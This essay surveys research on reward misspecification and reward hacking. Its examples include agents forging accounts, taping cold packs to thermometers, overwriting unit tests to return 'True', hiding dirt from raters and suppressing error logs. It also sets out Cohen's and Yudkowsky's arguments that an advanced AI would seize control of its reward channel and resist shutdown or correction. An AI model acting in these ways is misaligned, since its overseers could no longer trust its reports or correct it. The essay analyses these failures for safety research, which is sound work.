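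In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC measure correlated with regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Estimating the distance in a continuous environment was harder. For a simulated robot arm, the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself should have been 0, but sampling noise raised the estimate to 0.90. The estimate for the reward's exact negative was 1.71, so the measure still ranked the candidates sensibly. All these tests had a known true reward to compare with, which designers usually lack.

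### Stopping early

The optimiser in the pension example searched all 1,000 trajectories. Suppose instead that it draws a few at random and keeps the one with the highest R.

| Trajectories drawn | Average R* of the one it keeps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 7.0 |
| 500 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 | −10 |

A small search nearly always misses the forgery and finds a good trajectory. A larger search adds little, because no honest trajectory scores above 9, and it is more likely to draw the forgery. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under quite general conditions, when a single setting controls the strength of optimisation, increasing it either moves the true reward steadily in one direction or makes it reverse direction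 exactly once.

Whether the decline happens depends on the extremes. R can be exceptionally high because the trajectory is exceptionally good or because the error is exceptionally large. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on this and reports that optimisation stays useful when extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. We can learn little about which case applies from the average error measured on ordinary trajectories.

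*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation. If we plot policies by how often they take each action in each state, they fill a many-sided solid with deterministic policies at its corners. Training on R moves the policy through this solid in R's direction. If the angle between R and R* is below 90 degrees, both rise at first. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower R*.

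They ran 30,400 experiments in grid worlds, random environments and trees, blending one random reward into another to get training rewards at various distances from the true one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. Because the rewards were random, this figure doesn't estimate how often the same thing happens with rewards that people design, but the experiments show that it can happen without an adversary or a special environment.

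The same geometry gives a stopping rule. If designers know that the angle is at most θ, they should stop once the gain in R, per unit of change in the visit counts, falls below sin(θ) times the length of the standardised R. Before that point, no reward within the angle can have started to fall, but this guarantee fails if the true angle is larger than θ. In the experiments the rule prevented every decline, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops early enough to be safe for every possible true reward, when only one is real.

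In the pension fund, 999 of 1,000 trajectories were tolerable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a world where most possible outcomes are nearly worthless compared with the present. An untrained robot in such a world falls over and does no harm, but a superintelligent one that maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange everything in view. Marklund and colleagues measure agreement by how many bits of information R carries about R*, and argue that under their conditions a very capable AI needs impractically many bits to avoid catastrophe. Limiting its capabilities by the right amount, however, gives valuable results. The argument depends on the assumption that good outcomes are so rare, which seems more realistic for an AI that can reshape its surroundings than for one that sorts parcels.

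### Staying near a reference policy

Designers can also limit how far the AI departs from behaviour they already trust. Suppose the reference policy picks one of the 1,000 trajectories at random, and the AI may not make any trajectory more than ten times as likely as the reference policy does. The AI's average error is then at most ten times 0.02, or 0.2. Within this limit, the AI maximises its average R by picking at random from the 100 trajectories with the highest R. The small average error is now enough protection, though it was not under free optimisation, because the AI forges the accounts only 1% of the time and its average R* is 8.4, compared with 4.5 for the reference policy and 9 for the best trajectory.

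Laidlaw and colleagues prove a more general result. Let π₀ be the reference policy, r > 0 the correlation between R and R* over the states and actions that π₀ visits, and σ and σ* the standard deviations of R and R* there. For any policy π that never does anything π₀ never does,

[J*(π) − J*(π₀)] / σ* ≥ (1/r) × { [J(π) − J(π₀)] / σ − √((1 − r²) χ²) }

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much π's visits differ from π₀'s. For the policy that picks from the top 100, χ² is 9. The theorem guarantees a gain of at least 2.3 in R*, and the actual gain is 3.9. For the unrestricted optimiser, χ² is 999. The theorem allows a loss of up to 14.8, and the actual loss is 14.5.

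Designers can therefore train on R minus a penalty for divergence. The penalty has to be stronger when the correlation is weaker, a point also made in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework. Chatbot training already uses a related penalty, which compares the probabilities of single responses. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for longer tasks, comparing actions alone can't give a general guarantee. In their simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range.

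They used several simulators to test their penalty on visits. In the traffic simulator, R was the average speed of all vehicles and the true reward was the negative of total commuting time. Without a penalty, the AI's cars blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited. The table gives the true reward in three of the simulators, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

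| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on R, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on R, with penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented disaster every time. In traffic and glucose control, it also achieved more than four fifths of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulator it achieved only about a ninth. These figures are for the best penalty strength the researchers tried, which they needed the true reward to choose. The theorem has a similar difficulty because r is a correlation with R*, so designers need trustworthy judgements of at least some of the reference policy's behaviour to estimate it.

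*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a weaker guarantee. It proves that its repaired reward is unhackable relative to just two policies, the reference policy and the one that is optimal for the repaired reward. Designers would then know that the new policy is no worse than the reference policy, but not that it is close to the best.

These guarantees all depend on the reference policy, so they are most useful when people already know roughly what to do. Marklund and colleagues note that rewarding outcomes is attractive because a designer could reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. If the cure requires an experiment that the reference policy would never run, Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the policy that finds the cure.

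## Rewards computed from observations and by programs

So far, R could be any function of the world trajectory. A real training signal is more limited, because a computer has to calculate it from the data it receives. If o(τ) is everything that sensors, logs and keyboards record about a trajectory τ, the signal has the form r(o(τ)).

Suppose a robot looks after a clinic's vaccine refrigerator, and its reward depends on the log of a thermometer inside. In a good week, the refrigerator stays at 4 °C and the vaccines remain usable. In a bad week, the cooling fails, the vaccines spoil, and the robot straps a cold pack to the thermometer. The log shows 4 °C throughout both weeks, so any formula that uses only the log must give them the same reward. If the good week is worth 1 and the bad week 0, that reward is wrong by at least 0.5 for at least one of them.

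In general, a signal can equal R* only if any two trajectories that produce the same observation also have the same R*. Adding sensors helps to meet this condition. A second thermometer would expose the cold pack, unless the robot straps one to that thermometer too. The designers need to worry only about trajectories that the robot can bring about, so a new sensor helps even if it only makes a bad week harder to disguise. They could ignore the cold pack, for example, if the robot had no arms to attach it.

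The designers might settle for a signal that is right on average. Suppose that under the clinic's old controller, the vaccines were usable in 998 of every 1,000 weeks with a steady log. A reward of 0.998 for a steady log would then be the best possible estimate for that controller, but not for a robot that has learned to use cold packs. That robot produces the same steady log with spoiled vaccines every time and still receives 0.998. Training changes the policy, so it can also change what a given observation is evidence of.

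### Yudkowsky's stronger claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a much stronger conclusion in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. The list appears on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He argues that no sensory signal is a reliable ground truth about whether an AI did what its operators wanted, because the AI can also get a high reward by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who generate the signal. For example, nobody knows a function of webcam input that, according to him, gives a high reward only in worlds that are safe for the people outside the webcam's view. He considers this a fact about the environment that holds for any AI design, and argues that even an AI whose goals matched the reward signal perfectly would kill us if it optimised that signal strongly enough.

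The claim about webcams is hard to dispute if the AI has enough freedom to act, but it doesn't by itself imply that the AI would kill anyone. If a safe world and a lethal one produce the same images, they earn the same reward, and an AI that cares only about reward has no reason to prefer the lethal one. Yudkowsky supplies the missing premise when he imagines an AI that kills everyone to "have control of your reward button forever after". People might switch the AI off or lower its reward, so removing them makes its future reward more secure. This requires an AI that plans far ahead and can win a conflict with people. It also requires training to produce an AI that pursues reward, which critics such as Alex Turner dispute.

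### Corrupted reward channels

An agent that knows its sensors may be faulty could try to allow for this. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied how well that can work. In their model, every state has a true reward, and a corruption function converts it into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a house robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower and so observes the maximum reward.

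Suppose the robot has 100 minutes to divide between standing in the shower and baking cakes. It observes a reward of 1 per minute in the shower and 0 per minute while baking. These observations could both be correct or both be reversed. If the robot spends k minutes in the shower, it earns a true reward of k in the world where the sensor works and 100 − k in the world where the sensor reverses the rewards. Its regret is 100 − k in the first world and k in the second, so the larger of the two is at least 50. The worst policy has a regret of 100. The robot can't learn from experience which world it is in, because it would observe the same rewards in both.

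Everitt and colleagues prove this in general and call it a no-free-lunch theorem. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret any policy can have. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. They admit that the result isn't surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. The theorem is useful because it shows that designers have to assume something about that connection.

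Everitt and colleagues next assumed that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have high true reward. Even under these strong simplifying assumptions, an agent that treats observed reward as evidence about true reward, rather than pursuing it for its own sake, does as badly in the worst case as one that simply maximises observed reward. With ten states that might be corrupt, two false readings can make it settle permanently in a state whose true reward is 0.1 when it could have had 1.

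The difficulty is that the agent learns about the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the sensor fails in the shower, no reading from anywhere else contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider sources that provide information about other states:

- the actions of a supervisor who knows the true reward, which indicate where it is worth going;
- stories, which describe the value of events happening elsewhere;
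- occasional careful human evaluations of a situation.

Suppose the true reward in the kitchen and in the shower is either 0 or 1, and at most one of these places corrupts readings. An ordinary agent reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. Both readings might be true, the kitchen's true reward might be 1, or the shower's might be 0. Now suppose the agent gets readings for both places wherever it is, and in each place it reads 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower. These readings must be true, because if either were false, both places would be corrupting readings, which the assumption rules out.

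If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of any state it can observe from more than 2q states, because a majority of the readings must be correct. Observing the reward from a single state known to be safe from corruption is also enough. The agent's average regret per step then falls to zero over time.

The guarantee holds only if errors depend on where the agent is when it gets the reading. Everitt and colleagues consider this natural for faulty sensors but less so for a supervisor who acts irrationally or misjudges situations. If every story in a library praises the same cruel custom, reading more of them won't correct the error. Changing viewpoint also doesn't help when no viewpoint reveals the difference, as with the hospice robot's promise to a dying man that nobody else heard.

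### The box and the camera

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne describe how training could go wrong even if the designers could measure R* perfectly. Cohen explains the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In their thought experiment, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and the number is always correct. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the AI receives that number as its reward.

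The AI could explain its past rewards with either of two models. The reward is the number on the box in the *distal* model and the number the camera sees in the *proximal* model. The models fit the data equally well as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. But the AI can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the distal model. The AI's best plan is then to control what the camera sees, and to stop anyone from interfering, for as long as possible. The researchers conclude, in an article for The Decoder, that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

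Cohen's argument has six assumptions:

1. The AI forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. Experiments are cheap.
5. The actions open to the AI include some way of taking over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced AI will beat a weaker opponent in a game if winning is possible.

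A small calculation shows how assumptions 2 to 4 work together. Suppose honest work earns the AI 0.8 a day, controlling the camera would earn it 1, and the experiment costs it 0.5 once. If the AI thinks the proximal model has probability p, the experiment is worthwhile when

p × 0.2 × (days remaining) > 0.5

At a probability of 10%, the experiment is worth running if more than 25 days remain, so an AI that cares only about the next ten days wouldn't run it. At a probability of one in a billion, it is worth running only if more than 2.5 billion days remain, which is nearly 7 million years.

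Cohen accepts exceptions of both kinds. For an AI with a short enough horizon, experiments aren't worthwhile. A chess program is extremely biased towards the distal model, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on planet Earth that simulates a chess game. He has also designed an agent that violates assumption 2, though he thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning would produce agents that satisfy it.

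The designers might try to teach the AI the distal model by holding up the paper themselves during training and pressing a button to signal that the reward doesn't count. Cohen replies that these data would also fit another proximal model, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. More generally, the hypothesis that "reward is the number that arrives in the computer" fits any possible training data perfectly, because the data consist of those numbers, whereas the distal model fits only as long as the equipment works. Data alone can therefore never favour the distal model, so the AI would need to be biased towards it from the start. Cohen leaves open whether designers could create such a bias by making the proximal models complicated enough.

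Assumptions 5 and 6 limit the argument to very capable AIs. Cohen doubts that it applies to weaker ones, since people would switch off an AI they caught tampering, which makes tampering a poor way to get reward in the long run. This seems too reassuring about weak AIs, because people wouldn't switch off an AI for tampering they hadn't noticed. He also doesn't think other AIs could guard a very capable one. If the guards would also seize control of their own rewards given the chance, a more capable AI could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse.

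Cohen also answers the objection that trained AIs don't necessarily want reward, using the example of an AI that faces one unfamiliar video game after another. Such an AI has to work out during play what counts as success. It must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. This is a good answer for AIs that keep learning what to aim for while they act, but it is less persuasive for a system that received its last reward before release and does one narrow task. Cohen agrees that such a system might do its task well without reasoning about what it should accomplish.

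### Scoring predicted events

The box and webcam arguments are both about AIs that try to maximise a number they will receive in future. An AI could instead use its world model to predict what a plan would cause, and score the predicted events. The robot could then reject the cold pack because it predicts spoiled vaccines, even though it also predicts a perfect log.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two problems that such a design has to solve. *Reward function tampering* means changing the code that computes the reward. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through certain sequences of moves. In an extreme case, an AI could use this bug to set its own score. *Input tampering* means changing the information that the code receives, as the robot does with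 its cold pack.

In their running example, an AI pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Suppose one diamond and three rocks all start outside the goal area. The AI could also edit the reward code to count rocks as +1, or hang a picture of four diamonds in front of the camera. The table gives each plan's score under three designs.

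| Plan | Reward the AI will receive | Current code applied to the predicted camera image | Current code applied to the predicted grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push in the diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edit the code, then push in everything | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Hang up the picture | 4 | 4 | 0 |

An AI that maximises the reward it will receive prefers either kind of tampering to honest work. If it instead applies its current reward code to future events, it gains nothing by editing the code. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (2019). Daniel Dewey was among those who discussed the idea in 2011. Current-RF optimization doesn't stop the AI from hanging up the picture if the code takes camera images as input. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed defining the AI's utility on its model of the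 environment instead, which makes the honest plan the best one in the table. But Everitt, Kumar and Hutter note that Hibbard showed only in specific cases how this solves the problem.

Everitt and colleagues explain the general principle with cause-and-effect diagrams. An instrumental goal is one the AI adopts as a means to reward. An AI has an instrumental goal of influencing something only if its actions can affect that thing and that thing can affect its objective. If the objective doesn't depend on future versions of the reward code, the AI gains nothing by editing them, however capable it is. The diagrams can rule out an instrumental goal but can't establish that one exists, because a possible influence may have no actual effect.

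This answers the observation argument in principle, because the AI scores a predicted trajectory rather than o(τ). But it leaves at least four problems:

- **The current code may be wrong.** Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude the gaming of a badly chosen reward function from their definition of tampering. The boat that spun in circles in CoastRunners tampered with nothing.
- **The AI may resist correction.** If it judges the future by its current code, it has a reason to prevent its designers from replacing that code, since the new code would lead it to do things that score badly by the current one. Everitt and colleagues count blocking such updates as tampering too, so designers need some further way to prevent it.
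- **Someone has to define the score on the AI's model.** This is easy in a grid, where a programmer decides what represents a diamond. A learned world model might consist of millions of unlabelled numbers, and the designers would have to find "usable vaccines" among them. Yudkowsky says that there is no known way to direct an AI's goals at particular things in the environment instead of at functions of its sensory data.
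- **The predictions may be wrong.** The robot knows it used a cold pack, so it has information that the thermometer log lacks. But if it wrongly believes that vaccines survive a week at room temperature, a steady log will never correct it.

### Chess results, proofs and unit tests

The observation argument matters less when a program can check everything that the designers care about. AI companies train models on "verifiable rewards", which come from automatic checks of work such as mathematics and programming, not from people rating each answer. Some of these checks establish much more than others.

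Chess is the best case, because the program that scores a computer game reads the whole position directly from memory rather than through a camera. If the designers want only a win by the rules, every trajectory whose final position is a win gives them what they want, unless a bug lets the AI alter the memory, as in the Super Mario example.

Checking a formal proof comes close to providing a ground-truth reward. In a proof assistant such as Lean, mathematicians write a theorem in a precise language, and a small program checks that every step of the proof follows from the axioms. Unless the checker has a bug, a proof that passes establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not be the theorem the mathematicians intended. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone forgets to write "positive", an AI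 can refute the statement with 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and it earns the full reward if either a proof or a refutation counts. A formula that looks familiar may also have an unfamiliar meaning. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 when both are natural numbers (whole numbers from zero up).

These errors do occur, but they are much easier to look for than errors in the proof. A mathematician can examine a two-line statement even if its proof takes 200 pages. The remaining gap between r(o) and R* depends on whether this is the right statement and whether the designers wanted anything besides its truth, such as a proof that people can learn from.

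Unit tests establish less, because they only compare a program's outputs with the expected ones on chosen inputs. Suppose an AI has to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, and the expected outputs are "no" for 2023 and "yes" for 2024 and 2000. A function that returns "yes" exactly when the year is divisible by 4 passes all three tests but is wrong for 2100, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

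This function gives the wrong answer for 3 years in every 400. If the testers draw years at random, it has a 47% chance of passing 100 tests and a 2% chance of passing 500. This calculation assumes that the function doesn't depend on which years the testers draw. An AI that can read the tests can write a function that looks up the expected answers, and that function will pass any number of tests.

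Tests can also fail correct programs. If a test expects the error message "invalid year" but the task never mentioned it, a correct function that words the error differently gets no reward. Training then favours guessing what the tests contain over doing what the task says.

The AI may also tamper with the tests. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, mentions DeepMind researchers' example of a coding AI that gets a high score by replacing the unit tests with code that always returns "True". Running the tests on a separate machine, where the AI can't change them, would prevent this but wouldn't catch the leap-year error.

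In the comments on that post, Byrnes argued that developers should be able to correct the dishonesty of models like OpenAI's o3. He reasoned that if such a system can learn that solving a maths problem correctly is good, it can also learn that "flagrantly lying and cheating are bad", because feedback on both is readily available. This is plausible for an AI that deletes tests, since a program can compare the files before and after, but less so for a function that is wrong about 2100 if nobody thought to test that case. The word "flagrantly" matters because training can penalise only the cheating that somebody or something detects.

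Engagement and health figures are the weakest evidence of whether the intended goal was achieved. A count of likes can be accurate but provide little evidence of whether the posts were worth reading. In their paper on tampering, Everitt and colleagues cite Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to generate more likes. They write that if this is true and the algorithms are supposed to deliver useful content, then present-day systems are tampering with their reward. Similarly, a fitness tracker counts movements of the device, not the exercise they are supposed to represent.

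### Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, nevertheless propose using such measurements to train general-purpose AI. Their 2025 preprint, "Welcome to the Era of Experience", argues that future agents will learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. Their rewards would come from "grounded" signals, such as profit, exam results, energy consumption, heart rate or error rates.

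Silver and Sutton recognise that maximising one such signal wouldn't produce an AI that people can steer towards whatever they want. They suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs the reward. The reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken if the user asks to get fitter, or be based on exam results if they want to learn Spanish. The user would also report how satisfied they are, and the network would use these reports to adjust which signals it combines and how. A small amount of human feedback would then direct a large amount of learning from measurements.

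Byrnes replies that an AI could get a higher reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, drugging the user to sleep, or bribing whoever runs the Spanish exam. Changing the weights in the reward may not prevent this. Suppose an honest fitness programme yields 9,000 steps a day and 7 hours of sleep, while putting the tracker on a paint shaker by day and sedating the user at night yields 90,000 steps and 10 hours. Any sum that gives both figures positive weights is higher for the second plan. Capping the counts at 10,000 steps and 8 hours doesn't change this, since the second plan reaches both caps and the honest one reaches neither.

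The natural answer is that the user would complain. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver similarly says that if an AI started to make so many paperclips that people became distressed, it would detect their distress and switch to a different combination of signals. He adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe needs an enormous amount of research.

Byrnes raises the same objection here as he does to a reward button, that the AI could force people to give positive feedback. It could also alter people so that they show fewer signs of distress. His main criticism is that choosing flexibly among reward functions doesn't help if all the available ones are dangerous. He imagines a system that sets the weights on 100 different measurements and calls it "a 100-dimensional snake pit". He supports the claim that every option is bad with examples, not a proof, and he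 admits that he may have misread a vague proposal. The observation argument supports the narrower claim that, however the network combines its inputs, the result is still a function of the measurements and the feedback, so it must be the same for any two trajectories in which all of these are the same.

The dispute is therefore about whether people would find out about a harmful strategy, and remain free to object, while they could still stop it. Silver assumes in his paperclip example that they would. Byrnes agrees that this is usually true today, since developers can switch off an AI that misbehaves, change its reward and try again. He expects this to stop working once an AI plans well enough to anticipate being switched off and avoid it, for instance by hiding what it is doing. Successful demonstrations with less capable agents are weak evidence against his view, because he predicts them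 too.

Byrnes considers reducing the danger by rewarding only short-term results, such as an improvement in the user's fitness over the next hour. An AI with that goal has much less incentive to seize control of anything, for the same reason that Cohen's short-horizon agents don't test the camera. But it would also lose the ability to make good long-term plans, one of the main benefits that Silver and Sutton expect from agents that learn by experience. Byrnes thinks AGI probably needs long-term goals. He thinks a safe reward function for such an AI probably exists, but that nobody yet knows how to write it.

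## Human feedback as a judgement of what the human believes happened

In Silver and Sutton's design, users correct the reward by reporting how satisfied they are, and these reports depend on what the users think has happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early example in which such beliefs were sometimes wrong. An AI was learning to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand, and people rated its attempts from video. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because on screen it looked like a grasp. The raters were correct to approve of grasping, but they mistakenly believed the hand had done it.

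### The right values and a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this kind of mistake mathematically. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training an AI on people's ratings or comparisons. In their model, the AI sees the full state of its environment, but the rater sees only the observation o(τ). From this she forms a belief b(τ′ | o), which assigns a probability to each trajectory τ′ that might have taken place. Her rating is the average worth of those trajectories, weighted by her belief:

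F(τ) = Σ b(τ′ | o(τ)) × R*(τ′), summed over all τ′

The model assumes that the rater would give every trajectory its correct value if she could see all of it, so any error in F comes from her beliefs about what happened.

Raters often compare two runs instead of scoring one. Lang and colleagues assume that she prefers τ₁ to τ₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × [F(τ₁) − F(τ₂)]))

where β is a positive number that measures how consistently she chooses. If β is 1 and the ratings differ by 1, she picks the better-looking run about 73% of the time. These probabilities depend only on differences in F, so with unlimited comparisons a reward model can recover F except for an added constant. Training then looks for the policy with the highest J, which is now the expected value of F, while the designers still want the highest J*.

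Suppose a robot has to clean a living room while its owner is out, and she rates the room when she comes home. A clean room is worth 10, a room with dirt hidden under the rug is worth 2, and a room with dirt in plain view is worth 0. She can't tell a clean room from one with hidden dirt. If the robot tries to clean, it succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise leaves dirt in view. If it hides the dirt, the room always looks clean. Trying to clean is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, and hiding the dirt is worth 2.

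If the owner thinks a tidy-looking room is 80% likely to be clean, she rates it 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. The robot then earns 0.6 × 8.4 = 5.04 on average for trying to clean and 8.4 for hiding the dirt, so training on her ratings teaches it to hide the dirt.

She might try to prevent this by being less trusting. If she thinks a tidy-looking room is clean with probability p, she rates it 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p.

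| Her belief p | Rating of a tidy look | Average for cleaning | Average for hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3.6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 8.4 | 5.04 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Hiding scores higher than cleaning for every p. Hiding always produces a tidy look, while cleaning does so only 60% of the time, so the difference is 0.4 × (2 + 8p), which is at least 0.8.

Accurate beliefs don't solve the problem either. Once the robot always hides the dirt, the correct value of p is 0. The owner then rates every tidy room 2, which is what it is worth, but a robot that went back to cleaning would get an average rating of only 1.2. The problem would disappear if the rater knew which policy had produced each run and reasoned perfectly about it. The owner would then give a tidy room 10 after an attempt at cleaning and 2 after an attempt at hiding. Lang and colleagues point out this case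 but call it unrealistic.

More suspicion can make things worse. Suppose the hidden dirt attracts moths, so it is worth −3 instead of 2. An owner who thinks a tidy room is only 10% likely to be clean gives a tidy room a rating of −1.7. Hiding the dirt then earns an average rating of −1.7 and cleaning earns −1.02, but leaving the dirt in view earns 0, so the robot learns to do nothing.

In all these cases, the owner correctly evaluates what she believes happened. If that were enough for a ground-truth reward to agree with what we want, her ratings would qualify as one, but the robot would still not learn to clean.

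### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure how far ratings are from the truth with two quantities. A policy's overestimation error, E⁺, is the average amount by which F exceeds R*, counting runs where it doesn't as zero. Its underestimation error, E⁻, is the average amount by which F falls short of R*, counted in the same way. Together they account for the whole difference between how good a policy looks and how good it is:

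J = J* + E⁺ − E⁻

For an owner with p = 0.8, the two policies compare as follows.

| Policy | True worth J* | E⁺ | E⁻ | Average rating J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to clean | 6 | 0 | 0.96 | 5.04 |
| Hiding the dirt | 2 | 6.4 | 0 | 8.4 |

They then define two failures relative to a reference policy, for which they use the policy that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher E⁺ than the reference policy and gets a higher average rating.
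- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower E⁻ than the reference policy and is truly worse.

Their main theorem covers cases where the trajectory fully determines what the rater sees. If a policy with the highest ratings isn't truly best, and a truly best policy doesn't get the highest ratings, the highest-rated policy must show at least one of these failures. It has a higher J but a lower J* than the truly best policy, so by the equation above, its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. This requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻, and the other condition in each definition already holds.

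By these definitions, hiding the dirt counts as both failures whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. The second label fits badly because the robot isn't justifying anything. E⁻ falls only because the owner no longer has any clean rooms to undervalue.

A better example of overjustification is a robot that cleans and then leaves the rug rolled up and the sofa pulled out to show there is nothing underneath. Suppose this room is worth 9, because the owner has to put the furniture back. The robot still succeeds 60% of the time, so this policy both is worth and earns 5.4. Ordinary cleaning is worth 6 but earns 5.04. If the robot cannot hide dirt but the owner suspects it of doing so, training will favour moving the furniture. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work he did last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

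They also tested the theory on two small software tasks with simulated raters who read only a log. In one, the agent has to install the graphics package CUDA and can suppress error messages. A successful installation always prints a message, so an empty log means that the agent either hid a failure or never tried. A rater who thinks it probably never tried prefers an empty log to an error message, so the agent learns to suppress errors. If she is suspicious enough, the agent learns to install the package normally, and this switch happened at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted. Suspicion works here, although it fails in the living room, because a hidden failure leaves a different log from a success.

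In the other task, the agent installs the NumPy package, and a successful installation normally prints nothing. The agent can switch on detailed logging, which proves that it did the work but produces pages of output that the rater doesn't want. If she thinks an empty log probably means the agent skipped the installation, it learns to switch on detailed logging. If she is very trusting, it learns to skip the installation, since an empty log earns nearly full credit. The results matched the predictions in all but four of the settings tested.

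### Differences that ratings can't reveal

Part of the trouble is that ordinary RLHF treats a rating of what the rater believes as a rating of what happened. A more careful learner could take her beliefs into account. Suppose it knows that the owner thinks tidy rooms are 80% likely to be clean. From her rating of 8.4, it can infer that

0.8 × (worth of a clean room) + 0.2 × (worth of hidden dirt) = 8.4

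The true values, 10 and 2, satisfy this equation, but so do 8 and 10. An owner who preferred hidden dirt to a clean room would then give the same ratings as one who hated hidden dirt, and no amount of further data could distinguish the two owners. A robot trained on the wrong pair of values would hide dirt on purpose.

Lang and colleagues characterise everything about the reward function that the ratings leave undetermined. The ratings can't distinguish two candidate reward functions if the difference between them, D, has the same average under the rater's belief for every observation. In the example, D is −2 for a clean room, +8 for hidden dirt and 0 for visible dirt. Its average is 0 when the rater sees dirt and also when the rater sees none, since 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 8 = 0. Unlike potential-based shaping, such a difference can completely change which policies are best.

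The structure of the task sometimes removes the ambiguity. Lang and colleagues require each candidate to be a sum of rewards for the states along the way. In the NumPy task, only a constant D meets this requirement, so the ratings determine the true values. In the CUDA task, the ratings don't, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. A function that gives an enormous reward for succeeding with suppressed errors still fits the data if it lowers the reward for ordinary success to match.

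In a test of four versions of these tasks, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner given the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck, since the theory predicted ambiguity in that version too. They also give an example in which some reward functions that fit the ratings lead to even worse policies than ordinary RLHF. The test is a proof of concept, because the learner received a simulated rater's exact beliefs and exact choice probabilities.

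### Inferring values from mistaken ratings

One way to resolve the ambiguity about the living room is to collect ratings from the owner when her beliefs are different. Suppose she also rates tidy rooms left by a cleaning firm that she trusts only half the time, and gives them 6. Now there are two equations:

0.8 × clean + 0.2 × hidden = 8.4
0.5 × clean + 0.5 × hidden = 6

The only solution is a value of 10 for a clean room and 2 for hidden dirt. The learner has recovered the human's values even though she has never looked under a rug.

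Lang and Forré turn this idea into a general theory. They doubt that people assign probabilities to complete histories, and suppose instead that a rater thinks in terms of features, such as "clean" or "scary". Each trajectory has a true amount of each feature, λᵢ(τ), and the rater believes that what she saw has an amount εᵢ(o). If wᵢ is how much she likes feature i, then

R*(τ) = Σ λᵢ(τ) × wᵢ
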